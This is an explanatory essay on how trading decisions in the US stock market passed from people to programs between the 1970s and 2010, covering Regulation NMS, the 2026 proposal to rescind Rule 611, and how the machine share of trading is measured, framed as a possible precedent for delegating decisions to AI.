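# How algorithmic trading came to dominate stock markets, and what it shows about delegation to machines

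## What algorithmic trading is, and what the claim about it says

Algorithmic trading is trading in which a computer program decides some or all of an order's timing, price, size and destination. In the US stock market, people made almost all of these decisions in the mid-1970s, but programs made most of them by the end of the 2000s. *Equity Trading in the 21st Century* (Angel, Harris and Spatt, 2010) describes a gradual shift from human intermediaries to computers, with little human interaction or supervision in real time. Knight Capital, a trading firm with a stake in the subject, commissioned the paper, though the three economists kept control of its content. The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US share and futures prices fell steeply and recovered within about half an hour, did not reverse the shift.

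### An order on the New York floor, about 1975

Suppose a customer in 1975 wants to buy 1,000 shares of a company listed on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE). The customer chooses the share, the quantity and the kind of order. A market order is an instruction to trade immediately at whatever price is available. A limit order sets the worst price the customer will accept, so the trade may have to wait until the market reaches that price.

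In 1975, a customer's broker sent an order from a branch office to the firm's trading desk, which sent it to the firm's people on the exchange floor. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of share trading, found that this took between several minutes and an hour for a small investor's order, according to Vahey and Oppenheimer's *The Need For Speed*, a primer from the think tank Third Way.

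*Electronic Automation at the New York Stock Exchange*, which Keith and Grody wrote after the crash of October 1987, describes the next steps in the floor's basic routine, leaving out the exchange's computers. A floor broker collected the order from a booth at the edge of the floor and walked it to the "post" where that share traded. There the broker decided how to handle the order, including how much of it to reveal. This hardly mattered for 1,000 shares but mattered a great deal for 100,000, because traders who heard of a large purchase could buy first and profit when the price rose. Floor brokers therefore showed the full size only to people they trusted, although Angel and colleagues report that many large investors doubted their brokers could keep their expressions from giving orders away.

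Other brokers interested in the share, known as the crowd, stand at the post with the specialist, the exchange member responsible for trading in it. In *The Stock Exchange Specialist* (1970), Wolfson and Russo, who both worked at the SEC at the time, describe the specialist's two functions. As a broker, the specialist kept other members' limit orders in a loose-leaf notebook, the "book", and executed them when the share reached the limit price. As a dealer, the specialist bought and sold shares for their own account, with a duty to keep the market "fair and orderly".

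That duty left room for judgment. In Wolfson and Russo's example, the highest bid in the book is $20 and the lowest public offer is $20 3/8. The specialist may then add a bid or stay out. If the lowest offer is $24, the specialist must step in, but has some choice about the price and whether to buy, sell or do both. The duty had limits, since nobody expected specialists to bankrupt themselves. When prices fell after President Eisenhower's heart attack, specialists' net purchases came to 20.4 percent of all their buying and selling. In the sharp decline of 28 May 1962 the figure was 6.7 percent, partly because they thought prices would not soon recover.

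The customer's 1,000 shares may come from a broker in the crowd, from limit orders in the book or from the specialist's own holdings. An exchange employee within earshot marks the trade on a card, which a machine reads for the public ticker, and the floor broker reports back to the firm. People make every decision that affects how the order is carried out.

### The order book

An order book is the list of waiting buy and sell orders at each price on a trading venue. Today it is a computer record. A small invented one might look like this:

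| Price | Shares that buyers want | Shares on offer from sellers |
|---|---|---|
| $20.04 | | 500 |
| $20.02 | | 400 |
| $20.01 | | 300 |
| $20.00 | 600 | |
| $19.99 | 800 | |
| $19.97 | 900 | |

The best available price is $20.00 for a seller and $20.01 for a buyer. The one-cent gap between them is the bid-ask spread. A market order to buy 1,000 shares takes the 300 shares at $20.01, the 400 at $20.02 and 300 of the 500 at $20.04. The customer pays $20,023, which is $13 more than if all 1,000 shares had been available at $20.01. The cheapest shares left are the 200 at $20.04, so the spread is now four cents, until somebody posts a new order. A limit order at $20.02 would have bought 700 shares, and the order for the other 300 would have stayed in the order book as the new best bid.

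Liquidity is the ease of trading a large amount quickly without moving the price much. If 5,000 shares had been on offer at $20.01, this market would have been more liquid and the customer would have saved the $13.

Many of the orders in a book come from market makers, traders who continuously offer both to buy and to sell and who earn the difference between the two prices, called the spread. A market maker who buys 100 shares at $20.00 and sells them at $20.01 earns one dollar. The same two trades would have earned $37.50 at the spread of three-eighths of a dollar in Wolfson and Russo's example. This income compensates market makers for the risk that the price might fall before they sell, or that the person selling to them might know something they don't. Market makers who fear well-informed customers widen their spreads, which raises trading costs for everyone else.

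### The same order today

The customer now enters the order on a phone or a computer, and a program called a router, run by the broker, picks where to send it. *The SEC Takes Aim at the Trade-Through Rule* (2026), a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, counts 17 exchanges that trade these shares and three more that have been approved, compared with about eight in 2005. Brokers send many small investors' orders straight to dealers instead of to an exchange. The dealers must match or beat the best quoted price, and they often pay the broker for the orders.

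If the order does go to an exchange, it is subject to the trade-through rule, part of the 2005 package of rules called Regulation NMS. When one exchange displays shares for sale at $29.99, another ordinarily may not fill the order at $30.00 without first sending it to buy the cheaper shares. In June 2026, the SEC proposed abolishing this rule, and Lyudvig (2026), in *SEC Eyes Sweeping Market Reforms*, reported in October that changes to Regulation NMS could come in early 2027.

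At the exchange, a program called the matching engine pairs the order with one or more orders waiting in the book. It does the work that brokers and the specialist did at the post, but it follows fixed rules without discretion. Orders with the best price trade first, and on most exchanges the earliest goes first among orders at the same price.

The seller is often an automated market maker, a program that posts offers to buy and sell on behalf of a trading firm. The program set the price and the number of shares, and it may have changed both several times in the previous second. To change an offer, it cancels the old order and sends a new one, which is one reason cancellations have multiplied. On Nasdaq, the NYSE's main rival, traders cancelled fewer than 10 orders for each one executed at the start of 2002 and more than 30 by the end of 2009, according to data in Angel and colleagues' paper.

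Whoever took over the specialist's work did not automatically take on the specialist's legal duty. The Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* reports that as late as June 2014, the SEC's chair was asking staff for ways to bring unregistered trading firms under the rules for dealers.

People still take part in the modern sequence. The customer decided to buy, engineers wrote the programs, and staff at trading firms can switch them off. But after the customer presses the button, the order can become a trade without anyone looking at it.

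### Which jobs passed to machines

The two versions of the order differ in five jobs:

- Carrying orders: taking an order from the customer to the place of trading and bringing back the report. Wires and computers replaced clerks and the floor broker's walk.
- Matching orders: pairing a buyer with a seller. The matching engine replaced the meeting at the post.
- Splitting large orders: deciding how much of a big order to send to the market, and when. Programs took over much of this from floor brokers and from the trading desks of large investors.
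- Quoting prices: deciding at what prices to offer to buy and sell. Automated market makers replaced most specialists and other dealers.
- Choosing trades: deciding what to buy or sell in the first place. Some firms leave this to programs too, within limits that people set.

A computer can carry an order without making any decision about the trade, so a market can be full of computers and have little algorithmic trading. The NYSE was such a market for years. According to the SEC Historical Society's *Transformation & Regulation*, the whole floor had moved to an electronic book within 18 months of the 1987 crash, and computers then processed a growing share of orders. But specialists "still had to basically press the button", as the economist Larry Harris recalled. Algorithmic trading therefore took over decades after computers arrived.

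Splitting, quoting and choosing are the jobs that require something like a trader's judgment from a program, and two kinds of software do most of this work.

An execution algorithm splits an investor's large order into small ones and sends them to the market over time. Vahey and Oppenheimer give the example of a mutual fund that wants to sell 100,000 shares of Coca-Cola without alerting other traders. The fund might limit its program to 5 percent of the trading in each hour. If a million shares trade each hour, the program can sell at most 50,000 an hour, so the whole order takes at least two hours. A person decides to sell and sets the 5 percent limit, and the program chooses when to sell and how many shares to sell each time. Such programs helped shrink the average trade on the NYSE to about 300 shares by the end of 2009, half of what it had been five years earlier.

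High-frequency trading (HFT) is the fastest kind of algorithmic trading, and firms do it for their own account. It has no precise legal definition, but the Congressional Research Service reproduces a list of traits that the SEC drew up in 2010: very fast programs for generating and sending orders, computers in or near the exchange's data center, very short holding periods, many orders that the firm cancels soon after sending, and almost no holdings at the end of the day. Many HFT firms are market makers, so their programs both quote prices and choose trades.

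The two kinds of software are hard to tell apart from outside. SEC staff have warned that other algorithms also produce the usual signs of HFT in market-wide data, such as small trades and bursts of cancellations. A figure for the machine share, the fraction of trading volume attributed to machines, therefore means little unless the reader knows whether it covers all algorithms or only HFT firms.

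### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term normalization of deviance in her study of the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and its crew in January 1986. Cliff and Northrop summarize the idea in *The Global Financial Markets*, a review for the British government. The people who run a complex system do not know exactly where its safe limits lie. When something happens outside the range they expected and no disaster follows, they take the good outcome as evidence that the safe range is wider than they had thought, and they come to treat the abnormal event as acceptable.

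On the shuttle, the events were burns through the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in the booster rockets. Engineers had known of the problem since 1977, and NASA and the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had discussed at length that it could destroy a shuttle. They kept flying shuttles until a seal failed and destroyed one.

People normalize deviance, in Vaughan's sense, only if they treat survival as evidence of safety. Those who know that a system sometimes fails, and accept the failures because its benefits are larger, have not normalized deviance, whether or not their choice is right.

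### The claim and the evidence for it

In a short version of this history, machines took over the stock market without any single decision to let them, few people noticed the change, and people then accepted the Flash Crash as tolerable. If all three claims are true, markets offer a precedent for handing decisions to AI step by step, but any one of them could be true without the others.

Rule-making records and the histories of exchanges and trading firms can help show whether anyone decided to hand trading to machines. Cliff and Northrop describe markets as the kind of system that grows piece by piece without a plan. Even without a single vote on machine trading as a whole, there could still have been many deliberate votes on its parts. Angel and colleagues, for example, credit Regulation NMS with removing regulatory obstacles to electronic trading. The important question is what the people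 who made such decisions thought they were choosing.

Whether the change went unnoticed depends on who was supposed to notice. We can test the claim by comparing measurements of machines' share of trading with dated statements by regulators, traders and the press. Keith and Grody give an early example that supports it. In 1966 the NYSE began to automate orders for fewer than 100 shares, partly to save floor space and rely less on pneumatic tubes. They write that few people understood at the time that the project had begun the era of automated order delivery.

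By 2010 specialists had noticed the shift to algorithmic trading. In January the SEC asked the public, in its *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010), whether the market needed new rules. Comments were due by 21 April, fifteen days before the Flash Crash. In February Angel and colleagues warned that there was no market-wide safeguard to deal with a computer-generated meltdown in real time. Cliff sent the British government a paper on the dangers of automated trading nine days before the crash. But algorithms already dominated trading volume by then, so we can't tell from these documents whether anyone was paying attention while the shift took place.

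The statement about the Flash Crash needs the widest range of evidence. Reconstructions of the day can show how far events went beyond what people had thought possible. Official responses and reports on later failures record what regulators changed, while interviews and fieldwork can show what traders and engineers came to see as normal. Cliff and Northrop think the crash was at least partly a result of normalization of deviance. They also think the process continued afterwards, when regulators offered circuit breakers (rules that halt or limit trading when a price moves too far too fast) and the industry largely accepted them as the only cure needed.

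The rival explanation is that people weighed the advantages and disadvantages and reasonably decided to accept the risk. Statistical studies are relevant because they test whether automation made trading cheaper and prices steadier. Models of machines trading with machines are also relevant, because if they imply that such crashes will recur, a decade without one is weak evidence that the danger has passed.

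## Rules and company decisions that moved trading to machines

The claim about whether anyone decided to hand the stock market to machines is the easiest of the three to check, because US regulators have to publish and explain their rules. Between 1969 and 2006, a start-up company, an association of dealers, Congress, the NYSE and the SEC each moved some part of trading from people to computers. Most of them were trying to solve a narrower problem, such as high commissions or dealers who didn't answer the telephone.

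### Screens and order wires, 1969 to 1978

Instinet opened in 1969 as a private network of computer terminals for pension funds, mutual funds and other institutions. Brokers then charged fixed commissions, which made large trades expensive. Instinet let institutions trade blocks of shares with one another without a broker. The computer carried the offers, but people at the institutions still decided what to trade and at what price.

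Nasdaq followed in February 1971. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), the industry body that policed trading outside the exchanges, built it to show dealers' prices on a screen. Until then, a broker had to telephone several dealers to compare prices, and an SEC study that Congress ordered in 1961 had pointed to automation as a remedy. *The Regulation of Trading Markets* (Mahoney and Rauterberg, 2018) explains that Nasdaq's computers at first displayed quotes but did not match customers' orders with them. Dealers still set prices themselves and traded by telephone.

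In the Securities Acts Amendments of 1975, Congress directed the SEC to help set up a "national market system" that would link the separate exchanges and dealers. Congress found that new data processing and communications techniques made more efficient markets possible. It also set five objectives, which the SEC listed again in 2010, including fair competition between markets and a chance for investors' orders to trade "without the participation of a dealer". According to Mahoney and Rauterberg, Congress saw automation as a way to let investors trade directly with one another. But Congress left the design open, and the Act itself did not take any job away from specialists or floor brokers.

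The NYSE followed in 1976 with its Designated Order Turnaround system (DOT), which sent small orders electronically from a brokerage firm's office to the specialist's post. The exchange wanted to process small orders more cheaply. Floor brokers no longer had to walk these orders to the post, but the specialist still carried out the trade.

In 1978 the exchanges linked their floors through the Intermarket Trading System, under a plan that the SEC approved. They agreed to avoid trading at a worse price than another exchange was showing. This early trade-through rule was weak, since an exchange whose better price had been ignored could only complain afterwards. But it helped floor trading for almost three decades, because it treated a quote that a person had to honor by hand the same as one that a computer would honor at once.

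### Program trading and the crash of 1987

By the mid-1980s, trading firms were using DOT for program trading, which had little to do with small investors. A program trade is an order to buy or sell a whole basket of shares at once. This was hardly practical for a firm that had to send brokers to hundreds of posts, but a firm connected to DOT could send all the orders within minutes. Some program traders bought shares and sold futures on a share index, or the reverse, whenever the two prices diverged. Other institutions used portfolio insurance, a formula for selling more as prices fell.

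On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index fell 22.6 percent. Angel and colleagues write that traders following computer-generated strategies caused problems that day and that failures of the exchanges' systems made the problems worse. The NYSE closed DOT to program trades the next day. In January 1988 a presidential task force under Nicholas Brady, an investment banker who later became Treasury secretary, put much of the blame on mechanical selling by a small number of institutions. It proposed circuit breakers and closer coordination between the regulators of shares and futures.

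The 1987 crash was probably the best opportunity before 2010 to decide that computers should do less, but the authorities put limits on them instead. The exchanges adopted market-wide circuit breakers in 1988, and the NYSE later restricted trading between shares and index futures on days of large price moves, a rule it dropped in 2007. The NYSE also responded to the crash by adding computers to the floor, but people there still carried out most trades by hand.

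### Nasdaq's dealers lose control of their quotes

The crash affected people at Nasdaq more directly. The NASD introduced its Small Order Execution System in 1984 to give small investors quick trades at the dealers' quoted prices. Dealers could choose whether to take part. During the crash many stopped answering their telephones, and customers couldn't sell. In 1988 the NASD, with the SEC's approval, made the system compulsory for dealers in Nasdaq's larger stocks.

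The system now made dealers trade automatically at their quoted prices, up to 1,000 shares in the most active stocks. Day traders, whom the dealers called bandits, soon learned to watch for news and trade against dealers who were slow to change their prices. The system was meant to protect small customers, but it also made quoting by hand riskier for any dealer who looked away from the screen.

In the 1990s private firms opened electronic venues such as Island and Archipelago, where a computer matched customers' orders without a dealer. The venues competed for traders who wanted speed and low fees. They needed no permission to replace human dealers. For some time, much of the public couldn't see their prices.

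The SEC adopted the Order Handling Rules in 1996, after bringing a case against the NASD over anti-competitive behavior by Nasdaq's dealers. When a customer's limit order was better than a dealer's own quote, the dealer had to display it or pass it to a venue that would. Dealers who posted better prices on a private electronic venue also had to make those prices available to the public. The stated aim was to give investors better prices. The rules let customers and trading programs compete with dealers on the public screen, so dealers lost part of their control over the spread.

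Regulation ATS, which the SEC adopted in 1998, gave the new venues a secure legal position by letting an "alternative trading system" register as a broker instead of an exchange. The SEC wanted to supervise these businesses without stopping them from trying new methods. Unlike an exchange, such a venue doesn't have to police its members or submit its rule changes for SEC approval. The rule made it cheaper to open a market without a trading floor, though it took no decisions away from traders. By September 2009, the SEC counted five alternative trading systems that displayed their prices, with 10.8 percent of share volume, and about 32 "dark pools" that did not, with 7.9 percent.

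In 2001 the exchanges finished switching to decimal prices, which the SEC had ordered to make prices easier to understand and to narrow spreads. The smallest price step fell from a sixteenth of a dollar to one cent, so a market maker who bought and sold 100 shares at the smallest possible spread earned $1 instead of $6.25. Nobody ordered human dealers to leave, but their work now paid much less. A firm could make money at that spread only if each trade cost it very little, and Salmon (2017), in *Keeping up with fast markets*, a Bank of England speech, lists low operating costs per trade among the advantages of automated market makers.

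### Regulation NMS

By 2004, trading in Nasdaq-listed shares was highly automated, while people on the floor still handled most trading in NYSE-listed shares. This was partly because of the 1978 agreement, which required electronic venues to respect the floor's slower quotes, but only when trading exchange-listed shares.

In February 2004 the SEC proposed a single trade-through rule for all these shares. It said the rule had to deal with the fact that traders could reach prices immediately at automated markets but not at manual ones. The first version would have let automated markets ignore prices at manual markets that were better by no more than a fixed amount. At a public hearing that April, two floor-based exchanges announced plans for "hybrid" markets that would add automatic trading to a traditional floor. Other speakers wanted no protection for manual quotes, and nearly everyone who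 wrote to the SEC about the matter agreed. The SEC published a revised proposal in December, and received more than 2,200 letters over the two rounds.

The commissioners adopted the rules three to two in April 2005. The SEC's release explaining the decision, *Regulation NMS* (2005), gives two main reasons for Rule 611: investors would trust the market more if they got the best displayed price, and traders would post more limit orders if other venues couldn't bypass those orders. SEC staff estimated that about one trade in 40 took place at a worse price than the best one displayed. Fidelity, a large fund company, objected that the staff's method was flawed and that the problem might affect only 0.4 percent of Nasdaq volume.

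Rule 611 protects a quote only if a computer will execute orders against it. When an order arrives with an instruction to trade immediately or cancel, the venue must fill it automatically up to the full displayed size, cancel whatever is left, reply to the sender and update the quote. No person may use discretion once the order has arrived. The SEC set no exact time limit, but it let other venues bypass a market that repeatedly took more than a second to respond.

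Suppose a specialist on a trading floor offers 500 shares at $20.00 and an electronic venue offers 500 at $20.01. Under the 1978 agreement, the electronic venue was supposed to avoid selling at $20.01 while the floor showed $20.00. A broker would send the order to the floor and wait for the specialist to respond, which typically took about 15 seconds, compared with one second at an automated market. If the specialist had already sold the shares, the broker might find that the shares at $20.01 had gone too.

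Under Rule 611, if the specialist offers shares at $20.00 and the electronic venue offers them at $20.01, the electronic venue can ignore the specialist's quote and sell at $20.01 immediately. If the prices are reversed, the floor can't simply sell at $20.01, because the electronic quote is protected. A manual market therefore has to respect automated quotes elsewhere, even though other markets can ignore its own.

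Two other parts of Regulation NMS put manual quotes at a disadvantage. Exchanges share the fees traders pay for market data, which came to $393.7 million in 2004 after the costs of running the data system. The new formula for dividing these fees gave no credit for manual quotes. The rules also let a venue post an automated bid at or above a manual offer, which it ordinarily couldn't do if the offer was automated.

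The SEC saw the change as ending a privilege, since the old agreement had made fast markets wait for slow ones. It didn't ban trading floors, and an exchange could switch between manual and automated quotes as long as it followed clear standards for doing so. But if an exchange relied on manual quotes, other venues would now trade past its prices.

The NYSE, the specialists' association and a group representing floor brokers all supported a trade-through rule. After the proposal was revised, the specialists' association supported protecting only automated quotes. Much of the opposition came from electronic markets and firms that traded by computer, including Citadel, a hedge fund company with a growing trading business, and Automated Trading Desk, an early HFT firm. These opponents thought competition would serve investors better than a rule about where orders must go.

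The two dissenting commissioners, Cynthia Glassman and Paul Atkins, made a similar argument. They pointed out that Congress had wanted the national market system to "evolve through the interplay of competitive forces". In their view, the original problem was an outdated agreement that kept electronic venues from competing with the NYSE floor. They objected that the majority was responding with a stricter rule and extending it to Nasdaq, where they thought competition already worked. They would have improved access to quotes first and added a trade-through rule only if the market still needed one. They did not ask the SEC to preserve trading by people. The commissioners disagreed about how electronic and manual markets should compete, but neither side defended the existing protection for manual quotes.

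### The NYSE Hybrid Market

Within weeks of the SEC's vote, the NYSE agreed to merge with Archipelago, by then an electronic exchange, and Nasdaq agreed to buy Instinet's electronic trading business. Investment Executive's *Regulation NMS is accepted by the SEC* reported that people cited the new rule as one reason for both deals. In December 2005 the NYSE's members, who included specialists and floor brokers, voted overwhelmingly for the merger. They were choosing to join a company whose business was electronic trading, though they weren't voting on whether machines should run the market.

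In October 2006 the NYSE began offering fully automatic access to its displayed quotes, under the name Hybrid Market. The exchange said it wanted to let customers choose between a fast electronic trade and an auction on the floor. The SEC later called Regulation NMS an "important impetus" for the change. Specialists could still trade and could build programs to quote for them, but an incoming order no longer had to wait for a specialist's decision. The exchange later replaced specialists with "designated market makers", who still help smooth out imbalances between buyers and sellers.

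The SEC compared trading in NYSE-listed shares before and after these changes:

| Trading in NYSE-listed shares | 2005 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of volume that the NYSE itself handled | 79.1% (January) | 25.1% (October) |
| Average time to fill a small order at the NYSE | 10.1 seconds (January) | 0.7 seconds (October) |
| Trades per day, all venues | 2.9 million | 22.1 million |
| Average size of a trade, all venues | 724 shares | 268 shares |

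We can't credit the whole difference to Rule 611. The NYSE automated its own market during the same years, new trading venues opened, and execution algorithms were already splitting large orders into smaller ones. Still, the NYSE had kept about four-fifths of the trading volume in stocks listed there through five years of decimal prices, Regulation ATS and electronic competition. It lost most of that share after the protection for manual quotes ended.

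### What the SEC wrote in January 2010

On 13 January 2010 the SEC's commissioners voted unanimously to publish a concept release on market structure, asking the public about possible new rules. SEC chair Schapiro (2010) said in *Statement on Market Structure Concept Release Before the Commission Open Meeting* that trading had accelerated from seconds to microseconds.

A little under four months before the Flash Crash, the release described HFT as "a dominant component of the current market structure". It reported that estimates of HFT's share of volume varied widely but were typically 50 percent or higher. HFT firms and other traders using their own money had largely replaced specialists and traditional dealers, and they generally did not have the specialists' privileges or duties.

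The SEC asked whether the new firms offered "phantom liquidity that disappears when most needed" and whether they should have to keep trading in difficult conditions. It also asked whether an order should have to stay in the market for at least a second before a trader could cancel it, and whether many firms with similar strategies could lose money at the same time and cause large swings in prices. As a reason for confidence, the SEC noted that the stock market had kept working smoothly in the autumn of 2008, when volume and volatility reached records.

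By January 2010 the SEC knew that machines dominated trading and could describe several of the dangers, but it hadn't decided what to do about them. In the release, the SEC told readers not to take its questions as leaning toward any conclusion, and it left open whether the new market was better or worse for long-term investors. Almost four years later, SEC commissioner Michael Piwowar complained that the agency had "effectively abandoned" the release, according to *Equity Market Structure Review Takes Shape* (Flanagan, 2014). By then the SEC had made several rules in response to the crash, but it hadn't completed the general review it had begun before the crash.

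### Drift or deliberate policy

Mahoney and Rauterberg call it "a safe bet" that neither Congress nor the SEC foresaw how competition based on technology would turn out. Congress wanted investors to need fewer intermediaries. The old intermediaries declined, but high-frequency firms took their place. The SEC wanted traders to display their orders, but many traders found new ways to hide them.

The 2005 release also supports this view. The majority wrote that when the interests of long-term investors and short-term traders conflicted, the SEC had to side with the investors. They added that it made little sense to say someone was "investing" in a company for a few seconds, minutes or hours. Less than five years later, the SEC was describing firms with very short holding periods as dominant. Salmon thinks Regulation NMS helped encourage these firms, because requiring trades at the best electronic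 price on any venue created brief opportunities for the fastest traders.

But the same release contains the best evidence that officials openly chose electronic markets. The majority expected Regulation NMS to bring "a significant expansion of automated trading" in exchange-listed shares, and they counted this as a benefit. They also knew that some professional traders' strategies depended on milliseconds, since they discussed these traders' objections to the rule. Larry Harris, a former SEC chief economist, wrote in 2011 that the agency's decisions had effectively determined the structure of the US stock market.

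I think both accounts are partly right, because they concern different jobs. Officials deliberately chose to have machines carry and match orders. None of the rules described here required a firm to let a program set prices or choose trades, but Rule 611 made it dangerous to do those jobs by hand. A person who posts a protected quote has to let anyone trade against it at once, and might not see bad news in time to withdraw it. Nasdaq's dealers had already learned this from the bandits. By choosing automatic execution, officials made automated quoting much more likely, whether or not they thought about this.

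So no single decision moved the whole stock market to machine trading, though the April 2005 vote came close to doing so for NYSE-listed shares. The vote was public, the commissioners argued about it for more than a year, and the majority predicted its main effect.

It is harder to say how much the rules mattered. Angel and colleagues think investors' demand for cheaper and better trading drove most of the innovation. Trading in Nasdaq-listed shares had become highly automated before 2005 without any trade-through rule. Salmon includes major currency and futures markets, which Regulation NMS doesn't cover, among those where fast algorithmic trading has gone furthest. This suggests that machines would have taken over much of the trading in NYSE-listed shares under other rules too. The old agreement probably delayed the change by protecting the floor, and Regulation NMS ended the delay.

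We can't be sure from published rules and comment letters what officials privately foresaw. A release explaining a new rule is the majority's case for its decision, drafted by lawyers who have to expect a challenge in court. Glassman and Atkins complained that the majority's reasons had been "a moving target", starting with the protection of limit orders and later including deeper markets and lower costs for investors. The comment letters came largely from firms with money at stake. Trading firms' decisions, such as replacing a desk of human traders with a program, usually left no public record, so a history based on official documents will tend to overstate the importance of regulators.

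### Rule 611 since 2005

Atkins, who voted against Rule 611 in 2005, returned to the SEC as chairman in 2025. On 11 June 2026 the agency proposed abolishing the rule, along with the restriction on bids that match or exceed another venue's offer. Atkins called the rule "a grave misstep", according to Law360's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Trade-Through Rule*. Newsfile's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Regulation NMS Rules 611 and 610(e)* (2026) quotes him as saying it was time to review the rule's "unintended consequences".

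The SEC set out its reasons in *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026). Because every exchange's best automated quote is protected, other venues and brokers have to pay attention to even a very small exchange. The SEC thinks this has encouraged companies to open more exchanges and has raised everyone's costs. The rule also hasn't achieved one of its main goals, getting traders to display more orders. In February 2005, 13 percent of the volume in NYSE-listed shares traded away from venues that display their prices. By January 2026, 47 percent traded off the exchanges. On the exchanges, the typical share of volume in company stocks that traded against hidden orders rose from 16 percent in early 2015 to about 31 percent in the spring of 2025. The SEC adds that brokers' computers can now find the best price without the rule, and that brokers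 still have a legal duty to seek the best terms for their customers.

These figures show that displayed trading's share has fallen, but not that Rule 611 caused the fall. Dealers pay brokers for small investors' orders, for example, and large investors have reasons unrelated to the rule to hide what they want to trade.

Citadel opposed the rule in 2004, but Citadel Securities, a market-making firm that grew out of the same business, now wants to keep it. A Chinese news report, 中财网's *华尔街巨头Citadel反对SEC废除股票最佳执行规则* (2026), describes the letter that the firm sent to the SEC in August. Citadel Securities argued that without the rule, brokers could more easily bypass the best public prices, traders would then have less reason to post good prices, and small investors would suffer. It estimated that abolishing the rule would save only about $250,000 a day, or $63 million a year. As a less risky change,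 it suggested protecting an exchange's quotes only if the exchange handles enough volume. The SEC's proposal had listed this kind of threshold as an alternative.

The commissioners voted unanimously to propose the change, according to the same report, and they may adopt it soon. Gayed (2026) reported in October, in *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges*, that a senior SEC official expected the rule to end in the first quarter of 2027.

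Abolishing Rule 611 would probably return very little trading to people. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation NMS Requirements* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the terms "automated quotation" and "manual quotation" would disappear from the regulation. Manual quotes would no longer be at a disadvantage under this rule. But a floor that reopened for manual trading would still have to attract orders from brokers whose routers can get a response elsewhere in a fraction of a second. The SEC's argument for abolition depends on those routers, which the agency expects to find good prices without a rule.

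Without the trade-through rule, human traders might gain a little in very large trades. Two traders who negotiate a block of shares by telephone at a price outside the best public quotes must now also send orders to take the protected shares quoted at better prices. Without the rule, they could trade the whole block with each other. Decentralized platforms, which are even more automated than today's exchanges, would probably gain too. On many of them, a program on a blockchain sets the price by formula and completes the trade. *SEC Moves Towards 'Tokenized Field of Dreams'* (Basar, 2026) reports that people in the industry see the rule as one of the biggest barriers to trading US shares as digital tokens on these platforms.

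## Measurements of how much trading machines do

In January 2010 the SEC wrote that HFT typically made up half or more of US share volume, a figure it took from other people's estimates. Trading firms did not have to report how much of their trading was done by programs, and many HFT firms preferred not to disclose it, so most of the early figures came from consultants. Regulators in Europe and in the US futures market later measured automated trading from order records, and their studies help explain why the consultants' estimates differed so widely.

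### Ways of counting

*High-frequency trading activity in EU equity markets* (Bouveret, Guillaumie and colleagues, 2014) compared several methods of measuring such trading. The study, done for the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, used records of 10.5 million trades and 456 million order messages from May 2013, covering 100 shares from nine countries.

The simplest method is to label whole firms. Bouveret and colleagues classed 20 of 394 trading groups as HFT firms based on the firms' websites and press coverage, sometimes checked with supervisors. They then counted everything those 20 groups traded. This total includes any slow trading by those groups but leaves out fast trading by investment banks. They expected the omission to matter more, so they treated the total as a lower bound.

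Order lifetimes can reveal the banks' fast trading, because only a program can cancel an order within milliseconds. Bouveret and colleagues counted all of a group's trading in a share as HFT if the quickest tenth of its order changes and cancellations in that share took less than 100 milliseconds. This rule also counts any slow orders that a bank with one fast desk handles for customers, so the result is probably too high.

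Other methods use message rates. One of the tests for an HFT firm in a German law that took effect in May 2013 is a rate of more than two messages a second, or 75,000 a day. Some researchers and regulators instead divide a firm's orders by its trades. That ratio is a poor guide to speed, because a program that updates its orders every ten minutes can have a high ratio. The firms that Bouveret and colleagues labelled as HFT had a median of about 18 orders per trade, but a quarter of them had about 3 or less.

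Some exchange companies, including CME, the largest in US futures, record whether each order came from an automated system. With these records, researchers don't have to guess from trading speed whether a machine placed an order, but they can't tell HFT from execution algorithms, since both count as automated.

Surveys can show choices that trading records don't. Crisil Coalition Greenwich's *U.S. Equity Program Trading Market Trends* drew on 2024 interviews with 249 traders at North American investment firms. US fund managers executed 46 percent of their program trades (orders for whole baskets of shares) by algorithm, up from 35 percent two years earlier, and still relied on brokers' sales traders for the rest.

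### Three shares from the same trades

Even with perfect records, the share of trading done by machines depends on what one counts. *Automated Trading in Futures Markets* (Haynes and Roberts, 2019) used CME's data to study trading from November 2016 to October 2018. Haynes and Roberts both work for the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator. The markets they studied included the E-mini S&P 500, a future on an index of 500 large US companies.

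Suppose that traders exchange 1,000 of these contracts in a day, in the proportions that Haynes and Roberts found:

- 553 contracts trade between two programs.
- 351 trade between a program and a person.
- 89 trade between two people.
- The other 7 trade away from the electronic platform.

If we count every contract with an algorithm on either side, the machine share is (553 + 351) / 1,000, or 90.4 percent.

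If we count buyers and sellers separately, there are 2,000 sides, and programs account for 2 × 553 + 351 = 1,457 of them, or 72.9 percent. In general, if *a* is the share of volume between two programs and *m* is the share between a program and a person, then the share of volume with a program on at least one side is *a* + *m*, and programs' share of all sides is *a* + *m*/2.

CME's data don't identify HFT firms, but Haynes and Roberts also report automated trading by large accounts, those with at least 0.5 percent of a day's volume. This trading made up 52.7 percent of all sides, or 1,054 in the example. Many of these accounts behaved like HFT firms. Automated purchases and sales that cancelled out within a minute made up about 65 percent of all large accounts' trading. The group is an imperfect stand-in for HFT firms, since it may include some big execution algorithms and leaves out small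 HFT firms.

A journalist could therefore correctly report that machines did 53, 73 or 90 percent of the trading on the same day, depending on the definition.

The Congressional Research Service also confused these definitions in a 2016 report. It described CFTC figures for 2012 to 2014 as the share of volume with a program on at least one side: nearly 80 percent in currency futures, 62 percent in equity futures and 38 percent in agricultural futures. The figures look more like the programs' share when buying and selling sides are counted separately. For corn in the following two years, Haynes and Roberts found a program on at least one side of 68 percent of volume, but programs made up only 46 percent of the sides. The report's summary also presented some of the CFTC's figures as HFT's share, although they covered all algorithms.

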